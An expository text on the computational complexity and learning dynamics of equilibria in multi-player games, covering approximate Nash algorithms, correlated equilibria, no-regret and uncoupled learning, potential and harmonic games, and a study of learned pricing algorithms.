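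PPAD-ETH is easy to confuse with the better-known exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI disproved in October 2026. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. The new algorithm lowers the exponent from order n to order n(log log n)/√(log n), according to Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, explain that this doesn't directly contradict PPAD-ETH, whose usual form already allows reductions of that size. The bounds on equilibrium computation therefore still stand, but they depend on an assumption related to ETH.

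#### From 0.75 to 0.31

For arbitrary two-player games, the best polynomial-time guarantee fell from 0.75 to 0.5 in 2006 and to about 0.38 in 2007. The method that inspected one row, one column and mixed two rows gives the 0.5. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, note that any better guarantee has to allow supports larger than log N, so a rule that always mixes two or three policies can't achieve it. The guarantee reached 0.3393 in 2008 and then didn't improve for fifteen years, until researchers lowered it to 1/3 in 2023. (All the guarantees from 0.3393 on allow an extra error that users can make as small as they like.)

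*Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Deng, 2025) introduced LegoNE, a system in which a language model writes an algorithm from standard steps, such as "take a best response" or "mix two policies". LegoNE translates what each step guarantees into inequalities between payoffs, then looks for the largest deviation gain that those inequalities allow. That maximum is the algorithm's guarantee for games of any size. A language model using LegoNE rediscovered the best two-player algorithm of the time within hours. It also found a new three-player algorithm, which lowered the guarantee for three players from 0.6 to 0.5.

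In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered the two-player guarantee to about 0.3095. The earlier algorithms, which guarantee 0.3393 and 1/3, first adjust both players' mixtures until no small change reduces the larger of the two players' gains from deviating, then construct a better joint policy from the result. Both guarantees are tight, so a sharper analysis of those algorithms couldn't improve them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed new ways to mix the policies in the construction step and developed the proof. Li and Li began the project after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint whose guarantee was below 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

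Symmetric games have a slightly better guarantee, about 0.2929. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) obtains it by solving zero-sum games. Let A be the row player's matrix in the symmetric game. The first step uses an auxiliary zero-sum game in which one player picks a pair of policies (i, j), the other picks a policy k, and the first player receives A[i, k] − A[k, j]. Let v be the value of the auxiliary game.

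- The second player has a mixture x with max(Ax) − min(Aᵀx) ≤ v. Since xᵀAx is at least min(Aᵀx), a player who switches alone when both use x gains at most v.
- The first player's optimal mixture gives a distribution a for i and a distribution b for j, such that (Aᵀa)ₖ − (Ab)ₖ ≥ v for every k. Averaging over k with weights b gives aᵀAb ≥ bᵀAb + v ≥ v, and averaging with weights a gives aᵀAa ≥ aᵀAb + v ≥ 2v. No payoff exceeds 1, so when both players use a, switching gains at most 1 − 2v.

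The better of these two policies has an error of at most 1/3, because v and 1 − 2v can't both exceed 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then repair the policy a by mixing in solutions of smaller zero-sum games. One repair lowers the error bound to 0.323, thirteen lower it to 0.3, and further repairs bring it closer to 1 − 1/√2.

The error that algorithms can guarantee grows with the number of players. Deng and colleagues describe a known construction that turns a guaranteed error of α for some number of players into 1/(2 − α) for one more player. Starting from 0.5 for three players, it gives 0.67 for four and 0.89 for ten. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every joint policy has an error of at most 1, so 0.89 is almost no guarantee. They prove that this deterioration is unavoidable if PPAD-ETH holds, because for every error below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm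 can guarantee it, even if the game is symmetric and all payoffs are 0 or 1.

### What the hardness results mean for a table of twenty agents

These theorems describe how the worst case grows as tables grow. The hard games encode circuits in their payoffs, and no evidence suggests that tables of trained agents resemble them. For a ten-by-ten table, a computer can check all 184,755 support pairs within minutes, and the method of Lemke and Howson usually solves much larger tables easily. An error of 0.31 is too large to accept on such a table, because if the payoffs were win rates, a player could gain 31 percentage points by switching strategies.

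The sampling method is even less relevant at this scale. With 100 policies and an error of 0.1, (log N)/ε² is about 460, so the sample is larger than the list of policies. For an empirical game, simulation noise is usually a bigger concern than computation.

The hardness results still rule out a solver with a guaranteed polynomial running time for all general-sum games, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. They also apply to the underlying game that a table of agents summarizes, which may have far too many policies to list. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in a two-player game is harder still (NP-hard), so a solver that returns one equilibrium quickly may return a poor one, as the three-by-two example shows.

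### Why "zero-sum" helps little with three players

Adding a dummy player with a single policy can turn any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game without changing the original players' best responses. An algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve every two-player general-sum game, so the three-player games are at least as hard.

Zero-sum games with more than two players also need not have a single value. Suppose we make Bach or Stravinsky zero-sum by adding a dummy player who receives minus the two friends' total payoff. The dummy gets −5 in either pure equilibrium and −2.4 in the mixed one. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because the friends both want to meet and the dummy can't affect the outcome.

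#### Pairwise games

Zero-sum remains a useful condition if the players interact only in pairs. In a *polymatrix* game, each pair of players plays a two-player game, and each player uses the same policy against everyone and adds up the results. If all the payoffs together always sum to zero, a linear programme finds an equilibrium:

minimize Σᵢ wᵢ
subject to wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every pure policy s of that player,
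with each σᵢ a probability distribution.

The constraints are linear because player i's payoff from s is a sum of terms that each contain one other player's probabilities. At the optimum, wᵢ is the payoff of player i's best response. The players' current payoffs sum to zero, so Σᵢ wᵢ equals NashConv. Nash's theorem guarantees a joint policy where NashConv is 0, and the programme finds one. For ten players with five policies each, the programme has 60 variables, while the full table has almost 10 million joint policies.

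The dummy player usually breaks this structure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it receives 2 when both suspects stay silent, 5 when one defects and 6 when both do. This payoff is not a sum of one term for each suspect, because 2 + 6 does not equal 5 + 5. The dummy's payoff separates this way only when A + B is a row term plus a column term, and then the original game already has the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

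In pairwise zero-sum games, unlike two-player zero-sum games, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. Suppose player 1 must take 1 from either player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other. Player 1 gets 0 either way and the others have no choices, so both options are equilibria. Player 2 earns 1 in one equilibrium and −1 in the other, and player 3 earns the opposite.

#### Two teams

In a team zero-sum game, all members of one team receive u and all members of the other receive −u. If each team could coordinate perfectly, this would be a two-player zero-sum game. With two players per team and ten policies per player, teammates who share a random signal can randomise together over their 100 joint policies, and a linear programme solves the resulting 100-by-100 table.

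Without a shared signal, teammates must randomize independently. The team's payoff then contains products of its members' probabilities, so improving each member's policy separately may not lead to the team's best plan. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each team:

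| Teams | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium | Precision required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | Polynomial time | Exact |
| 2 or more against 1 | CLS-complete | Exponentially small error |
| 2 or more against 2 or more | PPAD-complete | Polynomially small error |

CLS is a class within PPAD that contains problems such as finding a point where gradient descent stops. As far as anyone knows, the problem is therefore easier when a team faces a single opponent than when it faces another team. The PPAD result doesn't cover a fixed error such as 0.01, and Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether Rubinstein's lower bound extends to games between teams of fixed size.

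They also prove hardness when u is a sum of pairwise interactions. The linear programme for polymatrix games doesn't apply here, even though the four payoffs in a two-against-two game add up to zero. Each player's payoff includes a term for how well the two opponents coordinate with each other, which isn't part of any pairwise game that the player takes part in. We can drop that term without changing anyone's best responses, but then the payoffs no longer add up to zero. The result is a network with common-reward games inside the teams and zero-sum games between them.

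### Correlated equilibrium

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring players to randomize independently. Robert Aumann proposed in 1974 that a mediator, or any shared source of randomness, could draw a joint policy s with probability μ(s) and privately recommend to each player their own part of it. The distribution μ is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by deviating from their recommendation, given what they can infer from it about the others' parts.

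This condition is linear in μ, so we can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff by linear programming:

maximize Σₛ μ(s) Σᵢ uᵢ(s)
subject to Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)[uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i, recommendation sᵢ and alternative sᵢ′,
Σₛ μ(s) = 1 and μ(s) ≥ 0 for every s,

where the sum in the constraint runs over the other players' policies s₋ᵢ. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the constraints, so the programme always has a solution. It needs one variable per joint policy, which means that its size is polynomial in the size of the table but still exponential in the number of players.

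For Bach or Stravinsky, write μ(B, S) for the probability that the row player hears "Bach" and the column player hears "Stravinsky", and so on. The four constraints are:

- row player told Bach: 3μ(B, B) ≥ 2μ(B, S),
- row player told Stravinsky: 2μ(S, S) ≥ 3μ(S, B),
- column player told Bach: 2μ(B, B) ≥ 3μ(S, B),
- column player told Stravinsky: 3μ(S, S) ≥ 2μ(B, S).

The total payoff is 5μ(B, B) + 5μ(S, S), which is largest when the friends always meet. All four constraints then hold however we divide the probability between the concerts. If we also require equal payoffs, then 3μ(B, B) + 2μ(S, S) = 2μ(B, B) + 3μ(S, S), so each concert has probability ½. This is the shared coin toss, which gives each friend an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 1.2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The friends still have to agree on a fair coin, but they can now settle this selection problem by choosing an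 objective.

A public coin only chooses between Nash equilibria. Private recommendations can do better, as this version of Chicken shows:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives each driver an expected payoff of 3, and the mixed Nash equilibrium gives 2.5. A mediator can raise this to 10/3 by choosing each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability ⅓ and telling each driver only their own move. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 5 and swerving would earn 4. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so either choice earns 2.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying. If the drivers could see both recommendations, a driver told to swerve would go straight whenever the other was also told to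 swerve, so obeying would no longer be an equilibrium.

A mediator can't get the suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate. Defecting is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so neither would follow a recommendation to stay silent.

#### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A weaker condition makes players decide before they hear their recommendation. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, no player can gain by ignoring the mediator and always using one fixed policy:

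Σₛ μ(s)[uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every policy sᵢ′.

For two players with ten policies each, coarse correlated equilibrium requires 20 constraints, compared with 180 for correlated equilibrium. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but some coarse correlated equilibria are not correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator in Rock-Paper-Scissors chooses with equal probability among the six outcomes that aren't draws and tells each player which action to play. Each player earns 0 on average and would also earn 0 by always playing one action, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Rock knows that the other will play Paper or Scissors with equal probability, and would earn ½ on average by playing Scissors instead.

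In two-player zero-sum games, this weakness does little harm. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' marginal distributions under μ, and let v̄ be the row player's expected payoff. The two players' constraints give max(Aȳ) ≤ v̄ ≤ min(Aᵀx̄), so the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ) is 0. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which the players can use without the mediator. In the example, both distributions are uniform.

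In general-sum games, coarse correlated equilibrium can allow absurd recommendations. Suppose each player in the coordination game that gives 10 for matching also has options A+ and B+, which count as A and B for matching but always add 1 to that player's payoff. If the mediator tosses a coin between (A, A) and (B, B), each player gets 10. A player who ignored the mediator and always played A+ would get 11 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 6. Neither player gains by ignoring the mediator, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players always use an option that is worse than another in every situation. Correlated equilibrium excludes it because a player told to play A would switch to A+.

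### Choosing a target

When choosing an equilibrium concept, whether agents can share a signal matters more than which concept is easiest to compute. A company that trains and runs a fleet of delivery robots can give them all the same random seed, so it has little reason to accept an expected payoff of 1.2 from independent mixing when a shared coin flip yields 2.5. Correlated equilibrium suits this case if each robot may still act in its own interest. If the company controls the robots completely, it can maximize the total payoff without an equilibrium condition.

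Agents from different developers may have no common signal when they meet. Nash equilibrium describes what is stable between them but doesn't determine which equilibrium they should play, so a developer should test an agent against partners that follow other equilibria. Coarse correlated equilibrium is attractive mainly because simple learning rules reach it in their average play. It is a weak standard for the behaviour of deployed agents outside zero-sum games, and anyone who uses it should at least check whether there are better alternatives to the recommended policies, such as A+.

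## Learning in general-sum games

The simplest way to train several agents is to have each one treat the others as part of its environment. Each agent can then use any single-agent method unchanged, such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, note that this is justified while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, but can fail once they adapt too. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes a feedback loop in which one player's behaviour changes as it learns about another, and the other player can observe this and change in turn.

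In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loop doesn't change which action earns more. If the other suspect cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns 4c − 5 on average and defecting earns 3c − 3. Both averages fall as the other suspect learns to defect, but defecting always earns 2 − c more. Two independent learners therefore end up defecting. If they start by choosing at random, learning lowers their average payoff from −2.25 to −3.

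In the coordination game, a player's best response can change as the other player learns. Suppose the row player chooses A with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.3. The row player should move towards B and the column player towards A. If both switch completely, they choose different actions, and they will keep doing so if each always responds to the other's last action. Small gradient steps avoid this. The players' probabilities of choosing A differ from ½ by a = 0.1 and b = −0.2, and each round changes these to a + hb and b + ha, for some small positive h. The sum of the two starts at −0.1 and grows in size by a factor of 1 + h per round while their difference shrinks, so both players settle on B.

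Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions, doesn't always prevent mismatched actions. Suppose the row player starts with half a count for B and the column player with half a count for A. The row player chooses B and the column player chooses A, and they then swap actions every round. Each player's frequencies approach ½, which is an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 5 per round, but both players earn 0 in every round.

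### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a three-by-three game in which even the frequencies of play never settle. The row player wants to choose the same number as the column player, and the column player wants to choose the next number up, with 1 following 3. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call it the first in a long line of such negative results.

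| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose all three numbers equally often, which earns each of them ⅓. Let both start with 1 and keep their current action whenever there is a tie. Fictitious play then follows this path:

| Rounds | Row, column | Who earns 1 | Row player's frequencies of 1, 2, 3 afterwards |
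|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | Row | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2–3 | 1, 2 | Column | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4–7 | 2, 2 | Row | 0.43, 0.57, 0 |
| 8–14 | 2, 3 | Column | 0.21, 0.79, 0 |
| 15–26 | 3, 3 | Row | 0.12, 0.42, 0.46 |
| 27–45 | 3, 1 | Column | 0.07, 0.24, 0.69 |
| 46–74 | 1, 1 | Row | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 |
| 75–118 | 1, 2 | Column | 0.64, 0.09, 0.26 |
| 119–184 | 2, 2 | Row | 0.41, 0.42, 0.17 |
| 185–282 | 2, 3 | Column | 0.27, 0.62, 0.11 |

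In Rock-Paper-Scissors the runs also get longer, but only by two rounds each time, so each new run changes the average less. Here each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before (the exact limit of this ratio solves λ³ = λ² + 1). A lap of six cells therefore takes almost ten times as long as the previous lap, which is long enough to swing the frequencies as far as before.

Both players earn more on average in the cycle than at the equilibrium. One of them earns 1 in every round of the cycle, whereas at the equilibrium the two together earn only ⅔ per round on average. In the long run, each player's average payoff in the cycle moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with ⅓ at the equilibrium.

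### What no-regret learning guarantees

A weaker form of convergence holds in every game. If every player's average external regret tends to 0, the average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by committing to one fixed policy in advance. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result.

Let μ(s) be the probability of the joint policy s, averaged over T rounds. Player i's average payoff is Σₛ μ(s)uᵢ(s). A fixed policy s′ would have earned Σₛ μ(s)uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ) on average against the same play by the others. If player i's total regret is Rᵢ, the second number exceeds the first by at most Rᵢ/T, so

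Σₛ μ(s)[uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ −Rᵢ/T.

As Rᵢ/T goes to 0, this becomes the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, however many players there are.

The same calculation gives correlated equilibria under the stricter condition that no player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Hart and Mas-Colell's regret-matching rules include versions for both kinds of equilibrium.

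Shapley's game shows that the guarantee does not ensure convergence to Nash equilibrium. The row player's regret stays constant while that player is winning and rises by 1 over each run that the player loses. After 282 rounds, each player's total regret is 5, or 0.018 per round. The average joint play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the players' action frequencies keep circling the only Nash equilibrium.

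The guarantee is weaker because μ is an average of joint policies, which can contain correlation that no set of independent policies has. Suppose the friends in Bach or Stravinsky learn to alternate between the concerts. Each earns 2.5 on average and has no regret. But if they instead play their average policies independently, each chooses either concert with probability 0.5 and earns 1.25 on average. Each could then gain 0.25 by always choosing their favourite. In a two-player zero-sum game, the separate average policies would have formed a Nash equilibrium.

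### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell asked whether a better rule could reach Nash equilibrium in every game. They call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current policies and that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The definition does not require players to be rational or to try to improve their payoffs. Nearly all the learning rules above are uncoupled.

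Their proof uses a game for three players in a circle, each with two options. Player i earns aᵢ for choosing the first option when the next player chooses the second, 1 for choosing the second when the next player chooses the first, and 0 when their choices match. Player i is indifferent when the next player chooses the first option with probability aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ). If every aᵢ is 1, the only equilibrium is for all three players to choose each option with probability 1/2.

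If a₃ rises to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability moves to 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, and the other two stay at ½. A rule that converges in both games must stay at the new equilibrium once it is there. But player 1 can't see a₃, so player 1 must also stay put at (0.524, ½, ½) in the original game. The same argument works for every value of a₃ near 1, so when the other two players are at ½, player 1 never corrects its own small deviations from ½. The same holds for players 2 and 3.

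Every diagonal entry of the matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium is 0, so the growth rates of small errors add up to 0. A stable equilibrium requires the real parts of these rates to all be negative, which is impossible if the rates add up to 0. The rule therefore can't have the stability that Hart and Mas-Colell require.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use only the current policies. It also requires a family of games in which the others' payoffs are uncertain, though they need to vary only by arbitrarily small amounts. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so this uncertainty does not arise. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law that requires coordination in either the equilibrium concept or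 the learning process.

#### Random search can succeed

Randomness and memory provide a way out. Young describes *regret testing*, a rule he developed with Dean Foster for two-player games:

1. Choose a mixed policy at random from all those with at most d decimal places.
2. Play it for s rounds and calculate the regret of each action.
3. If any regret exceeds a small tolerance, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the policy and return to step 2.

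With suitable settings, the players are close to an equilibrium in nearly all rounds. They never need to see each other's payoffs, but the search is close to exhaustive. With three actions and probabilities rounded to one decimal place, each player has 66 mixtures, so the pair has 4,356 combinations. With two decimal places, there are about 26.5 million.

*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that random experiments and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. Young reports their theorem that, for games in general, no uncoupled rule based only on a fixed number of past rounds makes play converge with certainty. The theorem does not apply to regret testing, because the player also remembers which mixture it drew.

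Foster and Young proved that even players who optimize exactly can fail to learn. If their unknown payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, there is a positive probability that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play doesn't converge to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Rules that can see every payoff

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) removed the restriction on information by letting rules use the whole payoff table, but still required them to be continuous, deterministic and without memory. They proved that in some games no such rule converges to the set of Nash equilibria in a strong sense, which requires the rule's long-run behaviour to consist of exactly those equilibria.

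Their example is a three-by-three variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. The loop surrounds a hole, while the space of all joint policies has none. Drawing every joint policy smoothly into the loop would be like shrinking a disc onto its rim without tearing it, which is impossible. So any smooth learning rule must either fail to reach the loop from some starting points or leave some equilibrium after reaching it.

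The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost all games lack. Milionis and colleagues therefore also considered approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, they found a set of games of positive measure in which no rule converges in their sense to the ε-Nash equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09. Players can still reach an approximate equilibrium in these games. A rule that moves straight to an exact equilibrium reaches one, but it fails their definition because it passes through other approximate equilibria on the way and leaves them.

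### Convergent rules that nobody can compute quickly

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that convergent rules exist for every non-degenerate game. Under the simplest rule, all players move in a straight line towards one chosen equilibrium. Another rule divides the space of joint policies into regions with one equilibrium each, and blends the directions of movement near the borders to keep the rule continuous.

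Both rules assume that someone already knows the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues ask whether players could compute each step in polynomial time, even if they needed exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. Under the straight-line rule they could not, unless P = PPAD, where PPAD is the class of problems no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. The direction of a single step defines a line through an equilibrium, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find any equilibrium on a given line. Players who could compute one step in polynomial time could therefore also find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

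| Convergent rule | What follows if its steps take polynomial time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line to one equilibrium | P = PPAD | Proved |
| One region per equilibrium | NP = RP | Proved |
| Any rule with an easily computed measure of progress | PPAD = CLS | Proved |
| Any rule at all | P = PPAD | Conjectured |

RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes, and CLS is the part of PPAD that covers gradient descent. Most complexity theorists doubt all three equalities, but nobody has ruled them out.

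The conjecture may be hard to prove. Biggar and colleagues show that if P ≠ PPAD, the natural approach of querying a hypothetical fast rule at a few joint policies and reconstructing an equilibrium from its outputs can't work. A convergent rule could take exponentially small steps in a familiar direction at the queried policies and make its progress toward equilibrium elsewhere. A proof would have to use something about how the rule computes its outputs.

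### Games in which every improvement climbs

Potential games do not have these obstacles. In these games, when one player switches actions and the others keep theirs, a single function, the same for all players, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In a common-reward game, the reward is such a function.

When players switch one at a time to policies that earn them more, each switch raises the potential, so they can never return to an earlier joint policy. A finite table has finitely many joint policies, so the switching must stop. It stops only when no player can gain by switching alone, so the final joint policy is a pure Nash equilibrium. If every switch raises the potential by at least g, and the potential's highest and lowest values differ by D, there can be at most D/g switches.

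Taking turns matters here. The players in the coordination game had a common reward, but they kept failing to coordinate because they switched actions at the same time.

#### The climbing game

Convergence doesn't ensure a good result. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the climbing game in 1998 to study teams that learn to coordinate. Both players receive the number in the cell:

| | a | b | c |
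|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner who still acts at random, the row player averages −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. The column player averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 from the same actions. Both therefore learn to choose c, which earns 5 when they both play it. The row player then discovers that b earns 6 against c, and the column player switches to b as well, which earns 7.

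The players stop improving once both choose b, which gives a payoff of 7. A player who tries a while the partner chooses b gets −30. If the partner chooses only between a and b, a is the better choice only when the partner chooses it with probability more than 37/78, or about 0.47. With only occasional random exploration, the partner's probability of choosing a is far lower, so the team stays at 7 although it could get 11 if both chose a.

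One remedy is for each player to remember the highest reward each action has produced. Once the players have tried every cell, the row player's highest rewards are 11, 7 and 5 and the column player's are 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. This works if rewards are fixed, but if they are noisy, one lucky result can permanently make a poor action look best.

#### Slow climbs

Fictitious play converges in potential games, but it can take extremely long. Consider a common-reward game shaped like a staircase:

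| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Players who start at 1 and take turns reach the 5 in four switches. In fictitious play they also climb one step at a time, but each player has to outweigh the whole history before moving on. The row player switches from 2 to 3, for example, only after the column player has chosen 3 for 28 rounds, because row 2 earned 3 in each of nine earlier rounds and row 3 would have earned nothing. With more policies, the staircase continues in the same way:

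| Policies per player | Switches when taking turns | Rounds of fictitious play before the best cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 38 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,025 |
| 5 | 8 | 54,332 |

Abernethy and colleagues list three papers from 2010 to 2026 that prove lower bounds on the number of rounds fictitious play needs in potential games. In one, from 2023, Ioannis Panageas and colleagues prove that fictitious play can need exponentially many rounds even in a two-player common-reward game.

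### Potential and harmonic parts

Most games are not potential games, but Ozan Candogan and colleagues showed in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2011) that every game has a potential part. They find it using a graph with a point for each joint policy. Two points are connected if one player acting alone can move between them, and each connection is labeled with that player's gain from the move.

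In a potential game, the gains from the moves around any closed loop add up to 0. In a *harmonic* game, the gains from all the moves available at any one point add up to 0, so whenever one move would bring a gain, another would bring a loss. Rock-Paper-Scissors is harmonic. When Paper meets Rock, switching would change the winner's payoff by −1 or −2 and the loser's by 1 or 2. Apart from payoffs that a player's own choice can't affect, every game is the sum of one potential game and one harmonic game.

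Shapley's game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. The potential part gives both players ½ in the six cells where someone wins and 0 in the other three. The harmonic part is Rock-Paper-Scissors with stakes of ½, after relabelling the actions. So the whole game is Rock-Paper-Scissors with a shared reward for avoiding draws. Fictitious play converges in each part separately but not in their sum, so knowing how a learning rule behaves in the two parts isn't enough to predict how it behaves in the whole game.

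*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, October 2026) proves a fast convergence rate in purely harmonic games for a broad family of learning rules, including optimistic multiplicative weights. With a small constant step size η, the distance from an equilibrium after t rounds is at most a constant times exp(−γη²t), where γ depends on the game. Halving the step size can therefore quadruple the number of rounds needed to reach a given distance. The distance is a divergence between probability distributions, and a bound on it also limits how much players can gain by deviating.

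The theorem holds for any number of players and for games with more than one equilibrium, where the starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach. All players must use the rule, and the game must satisfy a mild regularity condition. Lazarsfeld and colleagues use a wider definition of harmonic games, in which each policy can have its own positive weight. This definition includes every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

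Without the optimistic prediction, the same rules move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate if the players interact only in pairs, as in Matching Pennies. In a three-player simulation, the optimistic and extragradient versions converged, while the ordinary version diverged.

### Pricing algorithms that learn from each other

The policies in a general-sum table can be learning algorithms. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) built such a table in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* to test whether competing companies would choose pricing algorithms that keep prices high.

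Two sellers each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 6. The cheaper seller serves all the demand, which is 6 minus its price, and if their prices are equal, the sellers split the demand. If both charge 3, each earns 4.5, but a seller who undercuts to 2 earns 8. In a single round, the only pure equilibria are both charging 1, which earns each seller 2.5, and both charging 0.

Q-learning algorithms set the prices, each reacting to its opponent's last price. Each designer chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each, so the designers' table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Carissimo and colleagues simulated each of the million combinations 40 times, with 40,000 rounds per run, and used average profit over all rounds as the payoff.

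The designers' game has one equilibrium, in which both choose the same settings. The resulting prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher prices occur only with pairs of settings that at least one designer would want to change. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires someone to choose both algorithms together.

Earlier experiments had found high prices between identical Q-learners that gradually stopped exploring. Those studies evaluated the algorithms by their final prices, which left out any profits lost during exploration, and didn't test whether either designer would prefer other settings. The 2025 result covers one small market and one kind of algorithm, so it doesn't show that independently designed algorithms always compete.

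### Is equilibrium the right aim?

Shoham and colleagues object to judging a learning rule mainly by whether it converges to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. They illustrate the problem with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is always better for the row player, so the only equilibrium is (Down, Left), with payoffs of 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. In a repeated game, however, a learner also teaches when its actions affect what others learn. If the row player keeps choosing Up, an attentive column player learns to choose Right, which raises their payoffs to 3 and 2.

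A player who follows a no-regret rule can't teach in this way. When the column player chooses Right, the row player has a regret of 1 per round, because Down would have earned 4 instead of 3. This calculation assumes that the column player would have kept choosing Right, but that player would have returned to Left. For the same reason, two suspects who sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each have a regret of 1 per round, and Shoham and colleagues point out that a no-regret requirement rules out such cooperation.

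Shoham and colleagues separate five aims that papers often mix: computing a solution, describing how people or animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, designing a cooperative team, and earning a high payoff against other agents. The pricing study belongs to the third. Equilibrium matters little for a team whose designer controls every member, since the members can't deviate. For the last aim, they propose judging a learning rule by its payoffs. The rule should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, never earn much less than it could guarantee, and do well against copies of itself.

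The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published their article in 2007 with several replies. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, agree that researchers have turned to equilibrium too quickly, but defend studying when play comes to resemble one. They also argue that the point about teaching applies less in a large population where strangers meet at random. A player there is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, so teaching that opponent rarely benefits the player, and simply responding well to current play is close to optimal.

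Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, finds the framework too narrow. In simulated robot soccer, each player acts ten times a second on incomplete information, among 21 other players. This could be written as a game, but Stone sees little hope of finding its equilibrium. His own work instead asked which parts of the task agents could learn. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, also agree with much of the original article but think the field's central concerns are narrow.

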